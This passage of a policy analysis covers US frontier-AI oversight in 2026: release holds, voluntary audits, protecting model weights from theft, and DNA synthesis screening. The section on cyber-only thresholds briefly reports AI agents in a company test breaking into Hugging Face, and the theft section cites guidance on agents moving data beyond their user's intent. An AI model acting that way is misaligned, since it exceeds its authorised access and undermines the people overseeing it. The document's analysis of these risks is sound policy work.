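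Two weeks later, on June 26, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but gave it only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. Altman wrote that the company had planned an open launch but changed its plan "at the request of the US government". Within hours, Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). By July 8, OpenAI reportedly had the administration's permission for a broad launch.

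The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps together amount to licensing, because the government now decides which standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can have it. The LessWrong post made a similar argument based on the text of the order, before most of these steps were taken.

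The order does not legally create a license, which is permission that someone must get before acting or face a penalty. Developers do not have to apply for anything under the order, and it has no penalty. The argument that it creates a de facto license depends on fear of what officials might do under other laws. The Anthropic case is good evidence that officials will use those laws. The GPT-5.6 case is weaker evidence because OpenAI agreed to a request, although it did so two weeks after watching a competitor lose access to its own market. Altman later said of the Astra review, which was not compulsory, "But we of course did it", according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. His "of course" might mean that OpenAI did not feel free to refuse.

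The informal version is in some ways worse for developers than a licensing law, which would ordinarily come with a published standard, a deadline, written reasons for a refusal and a right of appeal. Companies currently have none of these. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, worries that a president could hold back one company's model while allowing the release of a model from a rival company in which his family had invested. It offers no evidence that this has happened, and it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's attempt to label the company a supply chain risk, and nobody outside the government can check whether that dispute affected the decision.

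Sacks had warned that voluntary review would turn into licensing. Frazier and Rozenshtein warned in May that if the order were abandoned, officials would get access through back channels, on terms they made up case by case. Both fears came partly true. The government did start to control releases, though it used export law rather than the order, and officials kept making case-by-case decisions after the order was signed.

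### Voluntary access and company-hired auditors

The strongest argument for early access is that officials could start a voluntary system in weeks and adapt it to a new model without a new regulation. Early access also lets defenders do useful work before a model is released, which most safety reviews do not. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought it was worth the drawbacks even with the 90-day period in the draft. The main objection is that the developer most in need of review can stay away, as the hypothetical rival illustrates. The Congressional Research Service adds that federal systems holding details of many companies' models would be an attractive target for hackers, so each company that takes part accepts some extra risk.

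The White House Accord on Super Intelligence relies on companies to check themselves. Trump signed the one-page agreement on September 29, 2026 with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes four layers of checks. A company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team makes sure the monitoring works. An outside auditor tests the whole arrangement, and an independent committee of the board reads the audit reports and makes managers fix what is wrong.

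The best feature of putting auditors inside companies is that they can examine a model for months, while the government may get a few weeks near the end. Sanger (2026) reports in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* that the companies also agreed to embed outside experts who could raise the alarm during development. The voluntary pledges that many of the same companies made to Biden in July 2023 did not include this. A board committee that receives a bad audit report could also delay a release without waiting for any official.

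The company chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. Financial auditors have the same problem, but they work to detailed published standards, and executives who lie to them can go to prison. The Accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no enforcement mechanism. In MeriTalk's *Trump’s AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience*, Bill Wright of the data storage company Everpure said auditors would need to see what data went into a model, how the model changed over time and what it did once deployed. The published summaries of the Accord include no commitment to give auditors that access.

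The timetable is also odd, because the auditors may spend their first month without agreed standards to audit against. On December 3 the companies agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim" to have a board committee meet by the end of January. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledges, told Sanger that the Biden White House had known voluntary pledges would not be enough and had therefore issued an executive order after them.

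### Independent assessors, and NSA's double role

The Federation of American Scientists wants to keep the order but add outside technical judgment. Under its October 2026 proposal, the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research and development centers as assessors. These nonprofits do research mainly for one government sponsor, and two of them, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, have worked on AI and cybersecurity. Federal officials would still make the final decision. NIST would consult NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organization does.

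The proposal responds to the criticism that NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. The criticism is sound, although the order weakens it a little. NSA's director has to consult other officials, and a covered model faces no automatic penalty, so a wrong decision matters less than it would under a licensing requirement. However, officials who have never seen the test results can do little to check NSA's decision, and the consequences are no longer purely voluntary once the administration is willing to use export controls.

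NSA may also have conflicting interests, because its defenders want flaws repaired while its spies often rely on unrepaired ones. A model that finds flaws quickly is useful for both jobs. The order requires limits on how the government may use a model during early access, but those limits are presumably in the framework, which outsiders cannot read. There is no evidence that NSA has misused a developer's model, but an outside assessor who knew the terms would be better placed than the agency to confirm that.

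How much would a second opinion help? If NSA missed 20% of dangerous models, and an assessor missed 20% independently, both would miss only

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4%.

An assessor who only reran NSA's benchmark would repeat most of NSA's mistakes, so the figure would stay close to 20%. The assessors would have to write some tests of their own, or at least check whether NSA's tests measure what they are supposed to. Afterwards, someone should compare the designations with what each model turned out to be able to do.

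The Federation of American Scientists admits that another layer takes time and money, but thinks this is manageable because these centers already have secure buildings and trained staff. Their independence is a harder problem. They have a clear advantage over the Accord's auditors because they take no money from AI developers, but they depend on government sponsors, and NSA is part of the department that would appoint them. They would be good at catching technical errors but less good at resisting a political decision. It would help to have NIST appoint them instead, or to require an unclassified summary of every disagreement with NSA.

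### A power to hold a release

Alstott's 2023 proposal would let officials block the release of an unsafe model, as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can block a rocket launch. It is the only one of the four designs that would work if a developer refused to cooperate. This power matters most for open-weight models because nobody can recall them after release, while a company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers.

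The FAA has some advantages that an AI regulator would lack. It can limit expected public casualties to 1 in 10,000 per launch, but nobody can yet calculate expected casualties for an AI model. The FAA also has up to 180 days to decide on a license application, and many AI models would no longer be at the frontier after a review that long.

The main objection to a hold is that officials would often use it on the wrong models. Suppose that 20 models a year come up for review and one of them is too dangerous to release. Suppose also that the test catches a dangerous model 90% of the time and wrongly flags a safe one 10% of the time. On average, officials would correctly hold 0.9 models a year and wrongly hold 1.9 (10% of the 19 safe ones). About two-thirds of the holds would be mistakes, even though this test is more accurate than any current test has been shown to be.

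Given those numbers, any hold on a release should expire quickly unless officials produce new evidence. Officials should still have the power to impose holds, because a wrongful release of weights might be a catastrophe that nobody can reverse, while a wrongful delay of two weeks is a nuisance and gives them time to run a second, different test.

The Center for American Progress reaches a similar position out of concern about abuse. It suggests that Congress may need to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule him. Courts might require some of these safeguards anyway. If judges treat a model's software or answers as speech, a law that blocks publication in advance will have to overcome the First Amendment's strong presumption against such restraints. It would need clear standards,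 quick decisions and prompt review by a judge, and the government would have to justify each refusal. Congress would also have to grant the power explicitly, because courts no longer defer to agencies that find large new powers in old statutes.

The administration prefers not to ask Congress. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in November that without a framework the public trusted, "535 legislators" might write a regulation that could kill the industry, according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. Bad drafting is a real risk, but the administration has already shown that it will stop a release when it is worried enough. If Congress is left out, companies still face holds, with no time limit and no promised hearing.

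### What a cyber-only threshold leaves out

A model that is mediocre at hacking but very good at explaining how to grow a dangerous virus would not be a covered frontier model, even if NSA ran its benchmark perfectly. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) confirms that the August framework's tests are cybersecurity assessments. AI Now Institute's *The new secret White House AI rulebook* includes the complaint that the framework, judging by what has leaked, neglects many core concerns about AI safety. The NIST testing center can still examine biological, chemical or nuclear risks under its own agreements, but a worrying result there doesn't trigger the order's system of early access and trusted partners.

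In September Anthropic reported that it had shut down several possible efforts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have produced biological weapons. The Accord is the broader of the two agreements because it covers biological and chemical threats, but unlike the other, it has no government tester.

Adding biology to the benchmark would only partly solve the problem, because the order's remedy, early access for defenders, is designed for software. A bank can use four weeks' notice to repair its code, but a hospital given the same notice of a model that helps people make pathogens can't vaccinate its patients against a disease that doesn't exist yet. Early access would achieve little in that case, so officials would have to rely on better safeguards, restrictions on who can use the model, or a hold on its release.

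The threshold also measures a model's capabilities but not how it chooses to use them, and some of the worst incidents of 2026 depended on those choices. Officials could have learned from a benchmark score that OpenAI's agents were capable of breaking into Hugging Face, but not that they would try. Two models with the same score can differ greatly in how often they go outside the systems they are allowed to use. Testers would have to count those cases separately, over many long runs.

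A review tied to the release date would also have come too late for the attack on Hugging Face, because the attackers were agents in a company's own test and no release was involved. By that date, the weights would have been on the company's computers for weeks, where a thief could copy them.

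## Protecting models and laboratories from theft

Testing, early access for trusted partners and a hold on release all depend on the developer controlling who can use the model. A thief who copies the weights ends that control permanently. If the theft happens soon after training, before the developer has finished adding safeguards, the thief may have few safeguards to remove.

Federal agencies help developers that want help with security, and they prosecute theft. Executive Order 14409 makes it US policy to protect American "ingenuity and intellectual property" from theft by adversaries, but its text in the Federal Register places no security requirements on the companies that hold model weights.

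### Who might steal a model

Criminals could use a stolen model for hacking and fraud, or demand money from the developer. Foreign governments have more time and money than criminals, and they can recruit or threaten people inside the company. Insiders are hard to stop because they already have access to the company's buildings and computer systems.

Several public cases involve employees. In March 2024 prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, with stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working with two companies based in China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024). In February 2026 the Justice Department announced charges against three Silicon Valley engineers over trade secrets from Google and other companies, and alleged that two of them had opened some of the material in Iran. These cases don't prove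 that employees are the main danger, because the FBI can arrest an engineer in California, while a break-in from abroad by a foreign intelligence service might go unnoticed.

An AI agent could also take the weights. NSA (2026) issued guidance on October 20 with CISA and the NIST testing center. The guidance lists moving sensitive data to unauthorized systems as one way an agent can exceed its user's intent. A developer that lets agents work on its own systems therefore has to restrict what they can access, as it does for staff.

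Protecting a model's weights leaves other valuable assets exposed to theft. A rival can ask a model many questions through its public service and train a cheaper model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Training methods are also valuable, and employees remember them and discuss them in meetings.

### RAND's five security levels

In 2024 a RAND team that included Alstott published a scale for judging how well a company protects its AI model weights. Each level is defined by the strongest attacker the defenses would probably stop.

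| Level | Attacker the defenses should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

A scale of security levels is useful because a system that keeps out amateurs may offer no protection against an intelligence service. Companies generally move up the scale by keeping fewer copies of the model weights, letting fewer people access them and having outsiders test their defenses more often.

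A company can also limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the model. If they can send out only one megabyte a second, copying the two terabytes of a trillion-weight model takes

2 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁶ bytes per second = 2 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 23 days.

A page of text is only a few thousand bytes, so those machines could still answer hundreds of questions a second. Security staff would have about three weeks to notice the theft.

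Outsiders have little evidence for placing a company on this scale. In October 2026 OpenAI said that it had designed its security program to protect against insiders, cybercriminals and nation states, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. Those are the attackers in levels 3 to 5. But the statement did not mention a successful test, which would be stronger evidence than a design goal. A company has good reason to keep the details of its defenses private, but it could let a cleared assessor examine them and publish only the level.

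### The arrest of an OpenAI engineer

OpenAI made that statement after the FBI arrested one of its engineers, Abdulrahman Alfozan, on October 9. Prosecutors allege that he hid an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco where staff discussed confidential research, business plans and dealings with the government. The Tribune's *Saudi National OpenAI engineer arrested for installing covert audio device*, which draws on the Justice Department's account, says company personnel found the recorder on September 30, about two days after it was installed. Security staff later found a similar device in a bag Alfozan had left unattended.

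The OpenAI employee is charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, a crime that carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. Prosecutors therefore don't have to prove that he obtained any technology. They don't explain in their complaint what he might have wanted to do with the recordings, according to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

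Alfozan is a Saudi national, but National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* notes that the authorities had not publicly established any foreign government's involvement. The court scheduled a detention hearing for October 19. The allegations were unproved when these accounts appeared.

If the allegations are true, strong protection for the weights would not have stopped a recorder from picking up a conversation about training methods. Checks based on nationality might not have helped either. The export rules on sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States generally exempt permanent residents, and The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says* reports that Alfozan had been one since 2020.

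OpenAI's staff found the recorder and used the company's own models to identify a suspect before calling the FBI. A company with a weaker security team might have missed the device, leaving the government with nothing to investigate.

### What federal agencies offer

NSA announced its AI Security Center in 2023. General Paul Nakasone, then NSA's director, said the country had to make sure that foreign actors "can't steal America's innovative AI capabilities", according to The CyberWire's *NSA will establish an AI Security Center*. The center is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center. NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* page includes theft among the threats the center deals with, but gives the center's mission as promoting secure AI in national security systems and the defense industry. That mission doesn't clearly cover a frontier developer that sells nothing to the military.

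The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) extends the offer to other developers. It gave NSA's center, the Defense and Energy Departments and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until October 3, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". Agencies may share intelligence about threats, help vet staff, run joint exercises to test a company's defenses and improve the security of data centers. The memorandum also mentions distillation, which The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* describes as a concern about China.

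Some of this help is hard to buy from private security firms. They can test a company's network, but they usually can't tell it what a foreign intelligence service is planning or check a job applicant against classified records. The memorandum doesn't require agencies to disclose which companies have joined or what help they received, so outsiders can't easily judge how useful the partnerships are.

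In September, NSA began replacing its directorates with five "mission centers", one of them for AI. Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, reported that the future of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which houses the AI security unit, was unclear. The unit was still issuing guidance in late October. Even so, a company about to share its weaknesses with the government will want to know that the same office will exist next year.

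The FBI handles most of the work after a suspected theft, and the June memorandum gave it a role beforehand. The FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence were to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier developers, according to DiMolfetta's *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). FBI Director Kash Patel calls protecting American AI one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. On November 5 the Justice Department added a task force aimed at foreign states, international criminal groups and people or companies engaged in fraud, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Prosecution may deter an engineer with a career and family in the United States, but it has much less effect on an intelligence officer abroad and usually starts after the thief has a copy.

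Export controls mostly help by limiting what a foreign thief can do with a model. Without enough chips, a thief can't offer a stolen model to millions of users. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes accusations that three people conspired to send millions of dollars' worth of controlled chips to China through Thailand. But running one copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training it did, so a small hacking team might not need to smuggle any. Requiring a license for the model itself restrains companies that obey the law, but it won't stop a thief, who won't apply for one.

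### Advice, contract terms or a legal duty

So far, the government has relied mainly on advising companies. Advice is quick to give, and companies may speak more openly to an agency that can't fine them, but it has no effect on a company that declines it. Good security costs money and slows staff down, so a careful developer can fall behind a careless one.

The government could instead make security a condition of federal contracts, which would not require a new law. The June memorandum already gives agencies a basis for this by calling for rigorous measures to protect the confidentiality and integrity of the AI systems they use. It also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. The contract terms would have to cover every copy of the model, because protecting the government's copy achieves little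 if a thief can take the same weights from the company's data center.

Contract terms have no effect on developers that don't sell to the government, and an agency that badly wants a model may not enforce them. SC Media's *Anthropic deploys engineers to NSA to aid Mythos use* describes reports that NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos despite a federal ban. The ban followed the Defense Department's decision to label the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic reportedly sent about six engineers to help NSA use the model. NSA may have had good reasons, but a developer could conclude that the government won't give up a sufficiently useful model over a security lapse.

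Alstott's proposed legal duty would bind every developer above a threshold, possibly 10²⁶ training operations, even those that want neither federal help nor federal business, so careful companies would no longer lose ground to careless ones. The duty would also cover the people who run the hardware, which matters when a developer rents its chips from a cloud company.

Choosing which level to require is the hard part. If Congress demanded level 5 immediately, companies might be unable to comply, since the memorandum refers to security research "that the private sector cannot undertake alone". A law requiring only level 2 would do little about organized criminals, let alone states. A workable law could require level 3 for every model above the threshold, and a higher level once tests showed that a model had dangerous abilities. Companies would need federal help to reach the higher levels, so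 the advice would still be necessary. Someone would also have to inspect the companies' defenses, because a company may not know how weak its defenses are until a skilled attacker tries them.

### The cost to research

The simplest way to reduce insider theft is to let fewer people near the weights. Suppose that each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing them in a given year, independently of the others. With 1,000 such people, the chance of at least one theft is

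1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5% a year.

With 50 people it is about 0.5%. The 1-in-10,000 figure is invented, but any small figure gives roughly the same twentyfold reduction.

The other 950 people now have to ask a colleague to run their experiments, or work through a system that shows them only results. Some of them may be studying how to make the model safer, which often requires looking directly at its weights. Giving outside auditors and government testers direct access also adds risk, since each of them is another person who could leak the model. Executive Order 14409 partly accounts for this risk by attaching confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider-risk conditions to the government's early access.

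Strict rules can also discourage people from talking. On October 9, the day of Alfozan's arrest, OpenAI said it had fired three researchers for violating its policies on sensitive information. The researchers published a letter describing how they were dismissed and objecting to the abruptness. Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who was right. But researchers who fear being fired over a conversation may also keep quiet about a safety problem, so a company with strict secrecy rules needs a protected way to report one.

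### Open-weight models

Open publication conflicts with a duty to prevent leaks. A company might reasonably guard a model until it has finished testing, but once it posts the weights online, anyone can copy them. The developer of a very large model might also need the agreement of Alstott's independent assessors before publishing it.

People who favor open models have a good reply based on the government's own needs. The June memorandum says that no company should be able to switch off an AI system that the military depends on. An agency that runs a downloaded model on its own computers already has that assurance. The memorandum also tells agencies to adapt both open-source AI and commercial products. Outside researchers can examine open weights without the developer's permission. If American companies stopped publishing open weights, many users would turn to Chinese models, which the US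 government can't recall.

These arguments are strongest for models well behind the frontier, because a thief would gain little that isn't already freely available. They are weaker for the best models. Someone who stole a leading American model in July would have gained hacking abilities that the open-weight Kimi K3 did not show in tests that month.

Open models may catch up with a closed model, so protecting it from theft mostly delays attackers' access to similar capabilities. If open models take eight months to match it, good security gives defenders about eight months to repair the flaws the closed model can find. That is a substantial benefit for a bank or a water utility, though it may not justify the most expensive protections for every large model.

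Current federal policy gives less scrutiny to open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released. In August the White House told leading developers that it would exclude these models from the voluntary testing program, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026). The exclusion spares developers a delay, but it isn't technically necessary, because a company could give officials access to the model for 30 days before publishing the weights. Unless the developer arranges some other early test, officials will get an open-weight model on the same day as everyone else.

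## Reducing biological risk: health agencies, security agencies and suppliers of genetic material

Someone who steals or downloads a model and removes its refusals would still need laboratory skill, equipment and materials to make a dangerous pathogen, possibly including genetic material that a company makes to order. Officials can therefore reduce the risk without changing the model, by requiring suppliers to check what they sell and who is buying it.

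As of early December 2026, federal policy requires those checks only for buyers who receive federal research money, and it won't fully apply until October 2027. How much the remaining gap matters depends partly on how much AI helps untrained people. The best public experiment on that question used models from mid-2025.

### Testing Alstott's claim

In 2023 Alstott wrote that existing models could help people outside governments to conceive, design and carry out biological attacks that would cause pandemics. In January 2024 RAND published an experiment in which teams planned biological attacks using either the internet alone or the internet plus a language model. Expert reviewers found no statistically significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were. This result didn't support Alstott's claim about planning, and the experiment couldn't test his claim about carrying out an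 attack because it involved no laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI help with laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use to carry genes into cells. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to have access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have only the internet. Participants had safety training and a stocked laboratory but no instructions for the tasks. The people who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, and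 Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. Both advised on the design but had no authority over it.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference means very little because, as Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains, one or two lucky participants could swing the result when so few succeed. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead, at 7.8%. The researchers had expected about 19% to succeed without AI and 40% with it, but the work proved much harder. They calculated that a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of finishing.

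Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that novices were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task with AI as without it, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI slightly reducing the success rate, having no effect, or more than doubling it. They put the probability of some benefit at about 86%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

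The results do help to limit how large the effect could have been. For the three central tasks together, the upper end of the interval is 2.35 times the completion rate without AI. That rate was 6.6%, so at the upper end about 15.5% of novices would have finished with AI, and roughly five in six would still have failed.

The AI group did get further before failing. Its members were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In growing cells, one of the central tasks, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. Those in the AI group who succeeded also did so about six days sooner.

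Success rates may have been low because laboratory work depends on physical skill that a chatbot can't easily put into words. Consistent with this, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and RAND studied the participants' conversations and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Developers can fix bad advice by training a better model, so success rates could rise with future models.

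Novices gained much more from AI on tasks done entirely at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that models let people with limited training in biology perform at or above expert level. An official who saw only those results would greatly overestimate what the same people could do in a laboratory.

### Newer models and more skilled users

The trial started with the best models available in June 2025, and participants had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Developers have since released several generations of better models, and nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial of them. Hong and colleagues warn that their result may not be a good estimate of the worst case.

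The trial also can't show how much AI helps people with training. Biologists might get more uplift than novices, who often don't know when a model is wrong or what to ask next, because biologists can reject a bad answer and try again. They might also get less, because they already know much of the information a model would provide.

The participants had some advantages over a real novice because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and used models without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. These advantages make the trial overstate what a novice could achieve alone. The trial also used older models, which makes it understate what AI can do now, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

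Developers' results from 2026 suggest that AI could also reduce the physical skill required. Over six rounds of experiments, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks used GPT-5 with an automated laboratory to test more than 36,000 reaction mixtures, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The cost of the ingredients for a standard test protein fell from $698 to $422 a gram, or about 40%. Machines did some of the handwork that novices find difficult, though the laboratory still needed people to keep it running. Specialists did this work for a legitimate purpose, so it isn't evidence that AI helps attackers.

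In September, Anthropic reported that it had shut down several possible efforts to use Claude for weapons-related biology. This is evidence that some users may be trying to do this, but it doesn't show whether Claude gave them anything useful.

Alstott's claim is hard to defend as a description of the models of 2023, unless "assisting" only means answering some relevant questions. The public evidence doesn't show that even models two years newer make a novice much more likely to succeed in the laboratory. His forecast that better models would keep lowering the barriers is more plausible. Laboratory trials take months to run and report, so officials who wait for one before acting will always be judging older models than the ones people are using.

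### How suppliers screen an order

Gene synthesis companies make DNA and RNA, together called nucleic acids, from a sequence that the customer sends as a text file. Biologists order them every day for research on subjects such as vaccines and crops. Laboratories can also buy a benchtop synthesizer, a machine that makes shorter pieces on site.

To screen an order, a supplier first checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to want the material. Software then compares the ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, a trained employee decides whether to fill the order, ask the customer for more information or report it.

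Human review is the expensive step in screening orders for genetic material. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, told KPBS (2019) that a near match "sucks up the time and energy of a highly-paid employee". She said that screening costs stay fairly constant while the price of making genes keeps falling, so screening takes up a growing share of a supplier's revenue from each order.

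The cost of screening also depends on how short a match the software looks for. US guidance long used 200 bases, and the new federal standard is 50. Looking for shorter matches catches more dangerous sequences but also flags more harmless ones. Related organisms share a lot of genetic code, so a short stretch from a dangerous microbe may also appear in a harmless one. A 50-base minimum also requires screening of many small orders that a 200-base minimum would exempt.

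Suppose, for illustration, that a supplier receives 20,000 orders a month. Its software flags 0.2% of them at 200 bases and 1% at 50 bases, and each review takes 45 minutes:

20,000 × 0.002 × 0.75 hours = 30 hours

20,000 × 0.01 × 0.75 hours = 150 hours

The supplier would need one employee full-time instead of for a few days. That is reasonable for a large company if screening at the shorter length catches even one dangerous order. It is harder for a small supplier, especially one whose competitors don't screen at all.

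Officials have also been changing what they count as dangerous. Older screening checks whether a sequence resembles that of an organism on a government list. Under the 2024 federal framework, suppliers were to start screening on October 13, 2026 for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they resemble nothing on the list. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, noted on October 2 that the government had not issued its promised guidance on how to do this. Testing for function is better in principle, but biologists don't know what every gene does, so suppliers need someone to maintain a common list.

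AI makes it more important to keep screening software up to date. In October 2025 researchers reported that the software had missed some AI-redesigned protein sequences in computer tests. They did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and screening companies had distributed fixes before the paper came out. In August 2026 scientists at Stanford and the Arc Institute reported 16 working viruses with genomes designed by AI. These viruses infect only bacteria and may lead to new treatments. But as AI-designed sequences become more common, software that passed earlier tests may need updating.

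### From advice to conditions on grants

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published the first federal guidance on screening in October 2010. Only 22 people and organizations had commented on the draft, according to HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010). The guidance was voluntary for suppliers. Industry turned the guidance into its own standards and updated them in 2017, and HHS revised the guidance in 2023, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026).

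Biden's 2023 order on AI gave the advice some force. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) followed it in April 2024 with the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, from HHS's Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), describes the main rule. Anyone who received federal money for life sciences research had to buy genetic material and benchtop machines from companies that followed the framework, though the companies mostly attested to their own compliance.

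On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety of biological research. It required officials to revise or replace the gene synthesis screening framework, and to propose legislation within 180 days. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes this deadline but urges the White House to talk to Congress sooner, because an executive policy tied to research grants could not reach everyone who buys DNA.

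Two months later, the AI Action Plan called for every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen both orders and customers. It recommended enforcing this rather than relying on voluntary attestation, and creating a way for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers.

The replacement arrived on November 5, 2026, 15 months after the deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out what the new policy, NSTM-6, requires. NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers. Federally funded researchers must buy from certified suppliers, which have to:

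- run every order of 50 or more bases through screening software that NIST has verified;
- verify their customers;
- report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and try to get test orders past both the software and the suppliers. This testing is the biggest improvement on 2024, because a company's own assurance doesn't show whether its screening works. Operators of the verified software will also report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, which partly meets the Action Plan's request for information sharing. This should make it easier to notice a flagged customer who tries another supplier.

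An institution that violates the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Payments also fall under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. Universities therefore have a strong reason to monitor their own purchases. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects this to add greatly to the workload of campus biosafety officers, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the policy.

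The 2024 framework called for manufacturers of benchtop machines to build in screening, according to a guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The new policy goes further by requiring machines to refuse any job that verified software hasn't authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. However, this rule applies only to new machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer to buy back or exchange older ones but doesn't require it.

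Drew Endy of Stanford told *Science* that the move from voluntary to verified screening was real progress. He also said that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money for it. The policy makes NIST's duties depend on available funding. If NIST can't verify the software on schedule, suppliers can't meet the central requirement.

### Buyers without federal money

The federal government does not require suppliers to screen orders from private companies, privately funded laboratories or individuals. The November policy says officials should encourage its use for all orders, but NTI found no enforcement of that provision.

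The gap may be smaller in practice, because a supplier that serves universities must already have verified software and trained reviewers, and running separate systems for public and private customers might cost more than screening everyone. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American market rules could also spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers want American customers. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own screening efforts.

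A supplier with no federally funded customers faces little market pressure to screen, so it can skip the checks and charge less. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank, argues that a universal screening rule would protect responsible companies, because competitors that refused to screen would lose access to the American market. Careful suppliers would then no longer be at a disadvantage at home, although the cost of screening would still raise prices for some customers.

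Support for such a law is unusually broad. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter from June signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, Nobel laureates, national security specialists and leaders of American companies that make DNA. The DNA makers' signatures count for more than the AI companies' because the DNA makers would have to pay for the screening, while an AI company gives up very little by supporting rules for another industry. However, Hopkins warns of regulatory capture, in which regulated companies gain too much influence over the rules. Large suppliers could favor requirements that small competitors can't afford.

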